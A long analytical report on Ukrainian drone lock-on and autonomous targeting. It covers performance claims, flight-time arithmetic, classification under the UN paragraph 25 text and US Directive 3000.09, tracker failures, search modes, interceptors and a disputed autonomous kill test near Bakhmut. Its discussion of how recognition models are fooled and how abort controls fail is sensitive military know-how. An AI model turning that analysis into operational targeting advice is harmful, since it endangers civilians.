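Nearly all the performance figures come from companies that sell the modules. According to UNITED24 Media, the manufacturer TAF says its Last Mile module can lock on from up to 500 metres but captures moving targets from only 150. RBC-Ukraine, citing *Le Monde*, reports that the TFL-1 guides the drone over the final 400 to 500 metres. DroneXL (2026) gives a maximum of 1,000 metres for the TFL-1 on a newer TAF drone, the Kolibri 10 Advance, including against a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. CSIS puts the best case for Ukrainian systems generally at 2 kilometres.

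A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years calls the technology "raw" in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) and says FPV cameras can't recognise targets at 500 metres.

These drones might struggle to lock on from far away because a distant target covers so few pixels in the camera's picture. At 400 metres, a camera with a 90-degree field of view takes in a strip of ground 800 metres wide. If its picture is 640 pixels across, a six-metre truck seen from the side covers about five pixels, and a person standing beside it is less than one pixel wide. At 2 kilometres, the whole truck is one pixel. Locking on from that distance requires a higher-resolution camera or a narrower lens, because enlarging a poor picture doesn't add the missing detail.

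The hit rates need similar care:

- **All of the first ten.** RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten TFL-1 launches in a test all hit. A module that hits 80 percent of the time would do that about once in every nine such trials.
- **From 20 to 80 percent.** Azhnyuk gave the Kyiv Independent this figure for one brigade and described it as preliminary. The company's more usual claim is two to four times as many hits, which from a base of 20 percent means anything from 40 to 80.
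- **93 percent.** NORDA Dynamics calculated this "mission effectiveness" for Underdog 0.8 from more than 1,000 combat reports, according to Military Aerospace's *Palladyne AI and NORDA Dynamics plan integration of swarm and terminal-guidance autonomy*. It is the largest sample, but the result depends on whether the company counted drones that crashed before the pilot could lock on.

Defence Matters pointed out that nobody had published independent test data on TFL-1 when the drone maker Vyriy began fitting it in 2025. The CSIS success rate of 70 to 80 percent is based on interviews. Lock-on seems to help a good deal under jamming, but the evidence is too weak to say exactly how much. None of these figures include what the drones that failed to hit their targets hit instead, which matters more for civilians than the success rate.

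DroneXL cites a report that Ukrainian factories make tens of thousands of drones with The Fourth Law's modules every month. Rozouvan (2026), in *Skyfall and Auterion delivering Shrike UAVs with Skynode S autonomy to Ukraine*, reports that deliveries of 50,000 Shrike attack drones with lock-on, paid for by the German government, began in July 2026. Auterion, the Swiss-US company that makes Skynode S, was also due to supply 33,000 modules under a US-funded contract, but these were mainly for shooting down Russian long-range drones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *US DoD to fund Ukraine purchase of AI-based C-UAS interceptor targeting systems*. Attacking an uncrewed target raises few of the problems discussed here.

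NORDA's chief executive, Nazar Bigun, spoke of "tens of thousands of combat applications" in TechUkraine's *Ukraine's NORDA Dynamics Lands $1M to Scale War-Tested AI Drone Technology* (2025). Around the same time, a Ukrainian soldier with the call sign Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that his side had not seen such systems widely used in practice. Both may have been right, because the army distributes the equipment unevenly.

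### How long nobody can intervene

A drone flying at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour, takes 20 seconds to reach a stationary target 400 metres away and 100 seconds to reach one 2 kilometres away. If jamming or terrain cuts the link at the moment the drone locks on, the pilot can do nothing for the rest of the flight.

| | Lock at 400 metres | Lock at 2 kilometres |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a stationary target | 20 seconds | 100 seconds |
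| Time to a truck driving away at 10 metres a second | 40 seconds | 200 seconds |
| Time to a truck approaching at 10 metres a second | 13 seconds | 67 seconds |
| How far a person can walk before a stationary target is hit | About 26 metres | About 130 metres |
| Time without a link if jamming begins 250 metres from a stationary target | 12.5 seconds | 12.5 seconds |

In the last row, a portable jammer beside the target blocks only the end of the flight, however early the pilot locked on. A pilot who locks on at 2 kilometres might watch for 87 seconds before losing the picture, and could in principle intervene throughout, compared with 7.5 seconds for a lock at 400 metres. A long lock distance is therefore bad for human control only when the jamming covers the whole approach, or when the pilot marks something at 2 kilometres that they can't properly see.

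Even with a perfect link, the pilot can't use all the time before impact. If the video arrives two or three seconds late and the pilot needs about another second to react, the pilot can't respond in time to a person who steps out of a doorway when the drone is 80 metres away.

### The ordinary case under the three tests

When a pilot marks one visible tank and the drone flies into it, the attack falls outside paragraph 25 of the UN report, and the drone is semi-autonomous under the US directive. DefenseScoop (2023) lists fire-and-forget munitions as an example of semi-autonomous weapons, and Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* describes TFL-1 as using the same principle.

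Losing the link doesn't change either result. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would not select and engage anything an authorised operator had not already selected. Under that rule, a drone could continue towards the marked tank but not look for a different one.

Whether the pilot has meaningful human control depends on how much they know about the target and how long the drone flies after they mark it. If a tank stands alone in an open field, the pilot sees it clearly and the flight lasts 20 seconds, they know nearly everything they need to, and losing the power to abort matters little. The UN and US classifications are the same for a van in a village street, marked from 2 kilometres away as a handful of pixels. But the pilot knows very little about the van,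 and anyone in the street has 100 seconds to walk up to it.

### When the tracker switches to something else

Combat footage from January 2024 showed a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition with a similar function, locking on to an armoured vehicle. According to the Institute for the Study of War, the munition turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. Nobody outside the manufacturer can say what went wrong in the software, but a tracker would fail this way if its stored image of the target had picked up some of the background.

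Although nobody chose the debris, a person had determined a specific target and the weapon missed it, as a badly aimed shell might. In a literal sense the machine did identify, select and engage the debris without human intervention, and the test in paragraph 25 is what a system "is capable of" doing. But that reading can't be right, because every tracker can make a mistake. It would make every homing weapon autonomous and leave the exclusion covering almost nothing.

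The US definition handles this more neatly because it depends on what the people responsible *intend* the weapon to engage. Under it, a drone that hits debris by accident is a semi-autonomous weapon that failed, and engineers are supposed to find and reduce such failures in testing.

A manufacturer could also write software that deliberately switches targets, attacking the most similar vehicle in view if it loses the marked truck. Users might like this, since the alternative is often a wasted drone. But no person would have selected the second vehicle, so the UN exclusion would no longer cover the attack on it, and a drone meant to work this way would no longer be semi-autonomous in the US sense. An accidental switch and a deliberate one could look identical from the ground, so an investigator would need the software or its specification to tell them apart.

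It also matters what the person chose. If a commander ordered an attack on a column of six trucks, a drone that jumps from the second truck to the third is still attacking the chosen group. But if the pilot marked the second truck because the third was an ambulance, the same jump makes the drone attack a vehicle the pilot meant to spare, and the software may not distinguish between the two cases.

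For human control, the pilot needs to know when the tracker is likely to jump to a different object, as it might in dense traffic, smoke or rows of similar vehicles. A company that publishes a hit rate of 93 percent could also publish how often its drones hit something other than the object the pilot marked. At that hit rate, 50,000 drones would produce 3,500 failed attacks. Most might end harmlessly in a field, but even if only a small share hit the wrong object, there would be many such hits.

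### When the software proposes and the pilot accepts

In the simplest version of lock-on, the pilot finds the target and the software tracks it using only its appearance. Other modules help find targets. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists three modes for TFL-1: manual tracking, AI targeting, and a neural-network mode tuned for armoured vehicles. ZIR, another Ukrainian kit in the CSIS study, detects targets automatically and locks on from a kilometre away. It can identify infantry, tanks, civilian cars and minivans, among other classes.

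A recognition system that can identify civilian cars may be safer than one that can't, because it can give them a different label. But labeling an object is not the same as deciding to attack it. The pilot still selects the target if the drone waits for the pilot to mark it, but not if the drone attacks unless the pilot refuses.

The screen has to make clear which of these is happening, because a pilot who believes that a coloured square means "possible target" when it means "attack in progress" has not chosen a target. Scharre (2023) quotes a rule from the revised directive that the controls must indicate which actions the operator needs to perform and which the system will perform.

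According to Just Security, the drones in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, carried software that could identify and prioritise targets and keep them flying after they lost their signal, while operators made the final selection on their screens. If so, the attack was semi-autonomous. Bombers parked on a military airfield are also about as easy to judge as targets get. An operator deciding whether to accept the software's proposals on a road full of vans would have a much harder task.

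NORDA Dynamics and the US company Palladyne AI plan to connect the Underdog guidance module to SwarmOS, software that lets a group of drones detect targets and coordinate which drone attacks each one. Underdog would do the same job as it does today, taking over once a drone had been assigned a target. The companies have not yet demonstrated the combination in public, Military Aerospace reports. As with Delta, the drones' classification as autonomous weapons would depend on whether a person or the software drew up the list of targets.

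### When the drone loses the target and finds it again

When a truck drives behind a barn and disappears from the picture, a good tracker estimates where it should come out and searches there.

If the drone loses sight of its target only briefly, finding it again is hardly a new choice. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel about 33 metres in three seconds, which puts it somewhere in a circle of roughly 3,500 square metres. After 20 seconds the radius is 220 metres and the circle covers about 155,000 square metres, 44 times as much, because the area grows with the square of the time. The smaller circle will usually contain only one truck, but the larger one may contain several, and the drone will then need more than the label "truck" to tell them apart.

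No government has specified how many seconds a drone can lose its target before finding it again counts as looking for a new one. A sensible test is whether there are still good grounds to treat the object as the one the pilot marked. A continuous track over open ground is enough, and a distinctive feature such as a damaged turret might be. A match in class and rough location is enough only if nothing else of that class is nearby. The US directive already applies this reasoning to missiles that find their target after launch.

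The Kyiv Independent watched a trial in western Ukraine that took this idea much further. A V-BAT reconnaissance drone photographed the practice target, a civilian car, from every angle. It sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone called the D4, which had to find the car with its own camera. Light rain blurred the D4's lens and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it corrected itself and reached the car without the operators touching the controls.

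A person had chosen one particular car, so both classifications probably still treat the D4 as a weapon sent after a selected target. A set of photographs is also a much narrower description than "any car". But the person's choice is less firmly tied to the car the drone finds than in an ordinary lock, because the D4 had no view of the car until it arrived. Another car of the same model parked in the same place might have matched the photographs, and a real car could have changed drivers during those 20 minutes.

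Current FPV modules may be too limited for the problem to arise often. Bison told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that a gust near the ground can carry a drone off course, and that the algorithm can't then start a second pass. This is a defect for the crew, but it makes the weapon easier to classify, because a drone that misses and crashes has not searched for another target.

### When the target surrenders or a civilian arrives

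An attack can become wrong even if the tracker works perfectly. A pilot can lock on to a soldier as well as a vehicle, and Azhnyuk told the Kyiv Independent that his software can hold its lock on soldiers hiding among trees. To do that, it has to ignore changes in posture, light and outline. If the soldier drops his rifle and raises his hands in surrender, the software will probably ignore that change too and stay locked on him, because he is still the same man.

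This does not change the classification under either definition. The pilot chose him, so the attack remains outside paragraph 25 and the drone remains semi-autonomous, even though the law now protects him. The same is true if a child runs up to a truck the pilot has marked. Such changes matter only under the test of meaningful human control, where the result depends on whether someone sees the change and can act on it.

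Software could in principle break off an attack when a person appears next to the marked vehicle. But that person would often be a soldier, and Kateryna Bondar's point that the software can't distinguish soldiers from civilians applies here too. Russian crews would also quickly learn to stand beside their vehicles or put up dummies. Breaking off can also be dangerous, because the Kolibri carries one to four kilograms of explosive, and a drone that swerves away from a truck in a village may hit a house.

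Those are reasons to design an abort function carefully, for instance by having the pilot choose a safe crash site before locking on. An abort function doesn't help if the link has failed, unless the drone can detect the reason to abort by itself. No Ukrainian manufacturer has shown that its software can detect a surrender.

### An old function or a loss of control

The Kyiv Independent compared lock-on to the focus tracking on any decent camera and called it "not exactly a technological revolution". That view has considerable merit, since fire-and-forget missiles have worked this way for decades. Vyriy's drone with TFL-1 cost only 18,500 hryvnias (about $448) in 2025, but a low price seems a poor reason to start treating the function as a matter for arms control.

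Low cost does change how armies use homing, though. An army with a few expensive missiles saves them for tanks and thinks about each shot, while one with tens of thousands of guided drones a month can send one after a single soldier or a parked van. Its pilots will choose many more targets, faster and from worse pictures. The function is the same, but pilots have more chances to misjudge a target, and more of the targets are likely to be doubtful.

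The objection about the power to abort is strongest when drones with lock-on are compared with drones flown by hand. DroneXL notes that a manually flown FPV drone usually crashes if it loses its link near the target. Jamming therefore stopped many attacks, including some that the pilot might have wanted to stop anyway. Once the link is lost, the pilot can't intervene with either kind of drone, but a drone with lock-on continues its attack.

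Lock-on looks much better than artillery on human control, because a gunner can't recall a shell either, and a shell won't follow a truck that moves. Human control over what gets hit has probably improved if Ukrainian crews use lock-on drones instead of shells. If the drones replace ones that a pilot steers to the end, control has weakened somewhat, depending on how many seconds the drone flies without a link and what can change in that time.

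Crews can also avoid jamming by using drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the video and commands without a radio signal. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that these now make up 70 percent of the drones the National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable adds weight and can snag or break, and it doesn't help a tired pilot hit a moving truck. But while it holds, the pilot can see someone raise their hands in surrender and turn the drone away until just before impact.

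That weakens the argument that jamming forces crews to give up the power to abort. If a crew has both kinds of drone at hand and the target is at the edge of an inhabited village, the duty of precaution is a reason to use the one with the cable.

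## Drones that look for targets themselves

Since early 2026, Ukrainian units have used cheap fixed-wing drones to attack fuel lorries 150 kilometres behind the front, too far for control by fibre-optic cable. Some of these drones carry recognition software that can pick out a vehicle after launch. Similar software runs in the interceptor drones that Ukraine uses against Russian attack drones, and developers have also tried it on the small quadcopters that fly at the front.

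The UN and US classifications depend on whether people chose a particular object or only a type of object, a place and a time. Official descriptions of the drones are vague on this point, so it helps to separate what crews use from what developers have tested or announced.

| Type of drone | In combat use | Tested, claimed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range strike drones | Automatic recognition and lock-on near the target area | Choosing and attacking a vehicle with no operator: one officer says his corps's drones can do it, but that policy leaves the decision to a person |
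| Front-line quadcopters | Lock-on to a target the pilot has marked | Searching for listed classes: claims since 2023, with poor results in several units' tests |
| Interceptors | Dozens of interceptions with AI help | A longer-range model, presented in June 2026, that locks on after an operator confirms |

### How a drone searches for a class of target

Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) points out that any system that finds and strikes targets by itself needs a target profile. For a drone with a camera, the profile might be a list of object classes and a minimum confidence score, and the crew would add map boundaries and a time limit. The recognition model draws boxes around objects in each video frame and gives each box a class and a score. If a box keeps a listed class and a high enough score for, say, ten frames in a row, the drone treats the object as its target. It then flies like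 any other drone with lock-on.

Someone has to choose the minimum score for an attack. If it is too high, the drone will fly past real tanks under camouflage nets, and if it is too low, the drone will attack tractors.

The risk also depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose a model recognises 90 percent of military lorries and mistakes 2 percent of civilian lorries for military ones. On a supply track where half the lorries are military, about one match in 46 is a civilian lorry. On a main road where only one lorry in twenty is military, the same model produces 45 correct matches and 19 wrong ones for every 1,000 lorries, so about 30 percent of its matches are civilian. A commander who knows only that the model is "98 percent accurate" on civilian lorries therefore cannot estimate what share of its matches will be civilian.

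### Long-range strike drones

In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described the software in its "middle strike" drones, which fly up to 200 kilometres behind the front. The drone navigates by comparing the ground below with stored satellite images, because Russian jamming makes satellite navigation unreliable. According to RBC-Ukraine's *AI drones behind severing of key Crimea supply routes, says Defense Ministry* (2026), the software takes control as the drone approaches a designated grid square. If the target is an air-defence position, the software finds a launcher or radar, locks on to it and steers the dive. *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (Konyk, 2026) reports that the drone locks on automatically when it identifies the "designated equipment or structure".

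"Designated" could mean two things here. If reconnaissance has found a particular air-defence battery in that square, people have chosen a specific group of targets and the software only picks which launcher or radar to hit, so the attack falls outside paragraph 25. If planners know only that air defences tend to be nearby, they have designated a class of targets, and the attack falls within paragraph 25. The ministry's account fits both readings. Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine says middle-strike drone operations are increasing pressure on Russian military infrastructure* leans towards the second, since it says middle-strike drones can scan the terrain and "independently identify targets" in the last kilometres. It lists the FP-2, Hornet and Bulava among Ukraine's drones of this type.

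An anonymous officer in the Azov corps of Ukraine's National Guard gives a more detailed description in The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*. Units divide a road into sections and send drones there in "hunting mode". Intelligence staff set priorities, such as a type of vehicle with a type of cargo. The officer said that AI tools and the operator then both select targets, and that a drone flying autonomously can recognise a type of target and attack it with no operator involved. But Azov's policy is that the operator decides.

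Nobody can choose a moving lorry as the target before the drone takes off, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes an hour and a half to cover 150 kilometres, and by then the lorry that reconnaissance saw has gone. A person can choose the lorry only if the drone sends back live video when it reaches the road. Azov has fitted its drones with Starlink, the satellite internet service, and with other links that the officer would not name.

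RSIS's *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026) calls these drones semi-autonomous and also says that AI guidance removes the need for a link to the operator. Both can be true when a drone attacks a bridge, or during the last part of a flight after the operator has marked a lorry. But if a drone with no link to its operator finds a moving lorry on a road, the drone has selected the target.

RSIS cites analysts' assessments of 130 strikes on Russian logistics vehicles in May 2026. There is no public count of how many of these strikes an operator confirmed.

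The ministry also says the software can tell real equipment from decoys by its shape, surface and engine heat. That should stop drones from attacking inflatable launchers, but a civilian lorry has a warm engine too, so the heat check does little to protect its driver. Russian crews have started painting white zebra stripes on their lorries. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports that the stripes are meant to defeat models trained on ordinary vehicle shapes and camouflage. The stripes may work for a while, but once developers have retrained their models on striped lorries, the paint will make military lorries easier to tell from civilian ones.

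### A known fuel tank and any armoured vehicle in a square

Suppose planners study pictures of a fuel depot and choose one of its six storage tanks. Jamming pushes the drone about 50 metres off course, but its software compares the layout of the depot with a stored picture, finds the right tank and steers into the middle of it. The attack falls outside paragraph 25 because people determined the specific target before take-off, even though the drone in a sense identified the tank without help. Under the US directive the drone is semi-autonomous, much like a missile that locks on after launch to a ship chosen by the people who fired it.

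A commander might order a drone to hit any armoured vehicle in a square five kilometres on each side. At 100 kilometres an hour, with a camera that covers a strip 500 metres wide, the drone would need half an hour to search the whole square. The commander doesn't know which vehicle it will find, or whether there is one. Paragraph 25 covers this attack. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive, and none of the exemptions from senior review applies to it.

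The first order can turn into something like the second. If the chosen tank is already burning when the drone arrives, the software might move on to the next one, which the planners may have spared because a workers' hostel stood beside it. Israel's SPICE-250 guided bomb has a comparable setting that lets the user decide in advance what the bomb may do about secondary targets.

That example comes from the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), in which Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, divides the duty to verify a target into four tasks. An attacker has to gather information about the object, judge how reliable the information is, decide whether the object is a lawful target, and confirm that the thing about to be hit is that object. People can finish all four before launching a drone at the fuel tank. They can decide in advance that armoured vehicles are lawful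 targets, but they can't confirm a particular vehicle before launch because the drone hasn't found it yet.

The ICRC holds that the user must be satisfied at launch that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful. Sari objects that there is nothing to verify at that point, so the ICRC's position would in effect make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC does not argue. The objection seems too strong for an area that contains only enemy armour, where one judgement can reasonably cover whichever vehicle the drone finds. It is much more persuasive when the software makes mistakes, because deciding that rocket launchers are lawful targets doesn't establish that the object on camera is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

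Sari sees three ways to complete the verification after launch. The drone can hand the decision back to an operator, do the checking itself, or break off whenever an attack would raise a legal problem it can't handle. He considers the first option self-defeating because it slows the attack. Azov's experience suggests otherwise, at least against lorries. If the officer's description is accurate, an operator usually makes the decision over a live link, and the campaign has still caused fuel shortages in Russian-held territory.

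Meaningful human control is much easier when the target is fixed, because planners can study it for days. They can learn when the night shift leaves, and the target will still be there. To have a drone search a road, they need to know about everyone who might drive along it. The roads in this campaign run through occupied Ukraine, so a driver whom the software mistakes for a Russian soldier may well be a Ukrainian civilian. RSIS reports that travel was restricted on part of the R-280 highway in May 2026, after Ukrainian drones had dropped mines. Searching a road that is closed to civilians is easier to justify than searching an open one, provided the crew knows that drivers are obeying the restrictions.

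### Front-line drones and the early claims for Saker Scout

The best-known early claim about a Ukrainian drone that searches for targets concerned Saker Scout, a quadcopter. *New Scientist* reported in October 2023 that the drone's maker said it could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had carried out some attacks without human involvement, on a small scale. If so, those attacks would clearly fit paragraph 25, because the 64 types are classes. But the claim came from the company, and later evidence makes it unlikely that many units used drones this way over the next two years.

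The Institute for the Study of War found in June 2025 that neither side had used AI drones at scale. It also described GOGOL-M, a large Ukrainian "mothership" drone that carries two FPV attack drones up to 300 kilometres. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, had announced that it could find and strike targets by itself. The institute considered it unclear how autonomous and effective the drone really was, because it was still in battlefield trials.

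Soldiers who tried AI targeting at the front in 2025 were not impressed. In Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia brigade, said that trees confused the software and that it could mistake a puddle with a metallic sheen for a vehicle. He found it most useful when the target was already on fire. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads Dignitas, a Ukrainian organisation that trains drone crews, said AI targeting worked best 40 to 120 kilometres away, against fixed and valuable objects such as radars. Strikes at that distance carry less risk of hitting Ukrainian troops.

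The situation had changed somewhat by the time Euromaidan Press published *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*. A National Guard developer who goes by "Walrus" said both sides already had fully autonomous capability but did not use it widely. Another programmer there said systems that search, decide and attack without supervision were still extremely hard to make reliable. An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces said that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests often missed targets that human pilots could see, including tanks standing in fields.

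These accounts are compatible, because a drone may be able to search for targets but do it badly. Neither paragraph 25 nor the US definition of an autonomous weapon sets a minimum accuracy. A drone that overlooks four tanks and attacks the fifth has still selected the fifth. Poor recognition is a good reason for a commander to leave the search mode off, but it does not make the drone less autonomous when the mode is on.

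### A search mode that is switched off

The Azov officer told The War Zone that a person "usually" makes the final decision, then said that policy leaves it "exclusively" to the operator. He also said the whole process could run without human involvement "if necessary". By his account, the search-and-attack mode exists, but policy normally prevents its use.

In the United Nations transcript, the chair reads paragraph 25 as depending on what a drone can do, and a rule does not change that. Azov's drones therefore seem always to fit the paragraph's opening description, even though the paragraph excludes each attack in which the operator chooses the lorry.

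It is less clear what "capable" means when something stronger than a rule keeps the mode off.

| What keeps the search mode off | Is the drone "capable of" searching and attacking? |
|---|---|
| An order to the crew | Yes |
| A password that the commander holds | Yes, because the drone already has everything it needs |
| A lock in the software that only the maker can open | Arguable; probably yes if the unit's own technicians could get round it |
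| Nobody has installed the search software | No |

The answer to the last question has to be no, because otherwise almost every drone with a camera and a small computer would count as an autonomous weapon. The third question is the difficult one in Ukraine, because units rebuild their drones, and a maker's lock is less effective when the unit can replace the part that contains it. Azov's technicians have changed the engines and communications of drones designed to fly 50 kilometres so that they can fly 250, and the officer said every unit should have its own drone laboratory. CSIS describes recognition and guidance modules that fit anything from a small FPV drone to a long-range one.

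A workable test is whether the unit could enable the drone's search mode before its next flight with the equipment and skills it has. It makes sense to treat the drone as capable of searching for targets itself if a technician can enable the mode in an afternoon, but not if that would take new software and months of training data. The UN group did not adopt such a test, and governments could reasonably prefer a stricter or looser one.

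Under the US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the need for senior approval depends on how a weapon is intended to be used. A mode kept for emergencies is still an intended use, so a US unit with Azov's drones and stated policy would probably need that approval for the drones. This is a practical matter for the Pentagon because the Hornet is American-made and US soldiers took part in a demonstration of it in Germany in March 2026.

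The drone's behaviour when it loses its link may matter more than the switch. Suppose Russian jamming cuts the picture while an operator is watching a road through a Hornet's camera. If the software then turns the drone away or crashes it in a field, the operator has kept control over what it attacks. If the software keeps searching and attacks the first lorry that matches its target list, the attack falls within paragraph 25, even though the jamming, not the crew, triggered the autonomous mode. The War Zone's interview does not cover what Azov's drones do when they lose their link.

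If a drone's search mode stays off throughout an attack, it does not affect human control over that attack. It is hard to prove that the mode stayed off, however, because the drone usually destroys itself. An investigator would depend on records from the control station, such as the video and the time the operator confirmed the target.

### Interceptors

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with large numbers of Shaheds, long-range drones that carry explosives. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer, makes an interceptor called P1-SUN Long that can detect a Shahed from up to 800 metres away. After an operator confirms the target, the interceptor locks on, follows and destroys it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine unveils long-range AI interceptor drone, NYT reports* (2026). SkyFall trained the software on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions.

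The Public's *Ukraine is testing AI-powered interceptor drones to combat 'Shaheds'* describes a demonstration in which the operator flew the first part of the flight, the software marked the target on the screen, and the operator then switched on automatic tracking. The company said its interceptors had made dozens of interceptions with AI elements since November, out of thousands in total. That puts AI-assisted interception in combat use, but on a small scale. With an operator confirming each Shahed, these attacks fall outside paragraph 25, and the interceptors are semi-autonomous under the US directive.

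Interceptions happen so fast that there is a strong temptation to remove the operator's confirmation. If a Shahed flies at 50 metres a second and the interceptor at 80, the interceptor closes an 800-metre gap in about 27 seconds from behind, or six head-on. One operator could not confirm many targets at that speed during a raid by hundreds of drones.

An interceptor that attacked any Shahed in its sector without confirmation would select its own targets from a class. Paragraph 25 would probably cover it, although the case is less clear than for a drone that hunts armoured vehicles. The doubt comes from the phrase "in a way that results in loss of life". A Shahed has no one on board, so a government could argue that an interceptor that recognises only Shaheds can't engage anything in that way. But the interceptor carries explosives and might mistake a Ukrainian helicopter hunting the same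 Shahed for its target, and the wreckage of a successful interception can kill people on the ground. A weapon also still meets the paragraph's description when a particular use of it only damages objects.

The US definition of an autonomous weapon doesn't mention lethality, so the interceptor would count. It might be exempt from senior review under the exception for supervised local defence of staffed installations, which also covers networked defences where the weapon is away from the installation. The exemption would fit a battery of interceptors around a power station quite well. It fits less clearly if an interceptor defends a whole city, or flies 40 kilometres out to meet a Shahed whose destination is still unknown. An interceptor that nobody can call off once its link fails does not qualify, because the exemption requires supervision.

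The Lowdown Blog (2026) describes ground robots armed with machine guns that use AI to help spot approaching FPV drones. The exemption for weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles could apply to these robots.

The ICRC's concern for people is a reason to treat interceptors leniently. An interceptor's target, an attack drone, is military by nature and has no one on board, so an interceptor would satisfy both main limits on targets that the ICRC (2026) proposes. A drone that looks for lorries is a harder case. The ban on targeting people would not cover it, even though it can kill the driver, because its target profile describes a lorry and not a person. But many lorries are not military by nature, so it may not meet the other limit.

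Militaries have long used defensive weapons of this kind. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, notes that the US Navy's Phalanx gun has been in service since 1980 and that such guns have mostly fired at missiles and aircraft in places with few civilians. Interceptors over Kyiv fly above a populated city, but human control is still easier to justify here than in any search for targets on the ground. Few objects in the sky look like a Shahed, and letting one through may kill more people than shooting it down. Commanders would mainly need to keep friendly aircraft out of the sector and, where possible, intercept over open country.

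Those reasons don't apply to other targets. An interceptor can safely treat anything shaped like a Shahed as hostile, but a drone looking for soldiers can't treat everything shaped like a person that way. The Lowdown Blog reports that SkyFall is also quietly testing software that can single out people, such as enemy soldiers. The ICRC's proposed ban would apply if a drone used this software to choose a soldier on its own, though Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) stresses that such a ban would not address every urgent concern about autonomous weapons.

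## The reported test near Bakhmut

Ukrainian drones may already have killed people whom no human had selected as targets. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (10 June 2026) reports a Ukrainian manufacturer's account of a battlefield test about two years earlier. According to the manufacturer, ten quadcopters flew to a stretch of the front near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine, and attacked whatever they found there. The evidence for this account is thin, but if it is accurate, the drones were autonomous weapons under any of the definitions above.

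### The manufacturer's account

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, chief executive of the drone maker Aero Center, described the test at a press event at Ukraine's embassy in London. SOFX's *Ukraine’s AI-Powered ‘Terminator’ Drones Made First Killings Without Human Control* (2026) reports that the drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what he called "Terminator mode". Onboard software then searched for targets and attacked them, while the crew had no link to the drones and received no video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. Piloted drones later flew over the area and found what he described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck". He said it was a one-time test that his side never took further.

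Glavnoe's *No operator and no communication* reports that an unnamed Ukrainian military unit ran the trial and that Kokhanovskyy was not present. The defence ministry did not comment. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that officials at the London event said people make the final decision in attacks planned with AI.

He also has an interest in the story because he sells drones, and he told New Scientist he would "love to operate without" Ukraine's restriction on autonomous attacks. He is now building a battery of 64 interceptors that need a person only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). But if he were promoting his drones, he would probably have claimed more than two soldiers and a truck, and saying that a Ukrainian unit did something the government forbids would be an odd way to advertise them.

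Accounts of the test leave unclear when it happened and who checked the results. Kokhanovskyy placed it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, but Ukraine's major counteroffensive around Bakhmut was in 2023, and by mid-2024 Russian troops were attacking nearby Chasiv Yar. Either the test was closer to three years old or he meant a smaller local counterattack. Niles writes that the company sent the drones that checked the results, while SOFX mentions unnamed investigators. The difference matters because a company's check of its own product is weaker evidence than a check by the army.

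| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| Did Kokhanovskyy give this account? | Yes, to New Scientist; the other reports draw on that interview |
| Did ten drones search for targets without a link? | Only his word, and he was not there |
| Did they kill two soldiers and destroy a truck? | Someone inferred it afterwards; there is no footage of the strikes |
| What happened to the rest of the ten drones? | Unknown |
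| How did the software recognise people? | Unknown |
| What kept the drones inside the area? | Unknown |
| Who authorised the mission? | Unknown |

The two bodies and the wrecked truck are weak evidence that the drones killed anyone, because artillery and piloted drones were constantly killing people around Bakhmut. Photographs of the place taken shortly before the test could show whether the damage was new, but nobody has published any. Even if the drones did all the damage, and each target took one drone, seven of the ten hit nothing that anyone reported. Those seven may have crashed harmlessly or hit something that the later flight missed.

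Three accounts that repeat the claim make it sound more certain, but none adds a second witness. OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, calls it the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. Small Wars Journal says the manufacturer "confirmed" the deaths, then adds "if true" a few lines later. Semafor kept the word "reportedly" but used the story to support an unqualified statement that fully autonomous weapons are already in use.

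Analysts had seen little sign of such weapons in the war. Freedberg (2024), in *The revolution that wasn’t*, quotes Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, who thought both sides were probably making only limited use of AI to improve their drones' aim. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that "killer robots" were not yet deployed in Ukraine. Both assessments are compatible with a single secret test.

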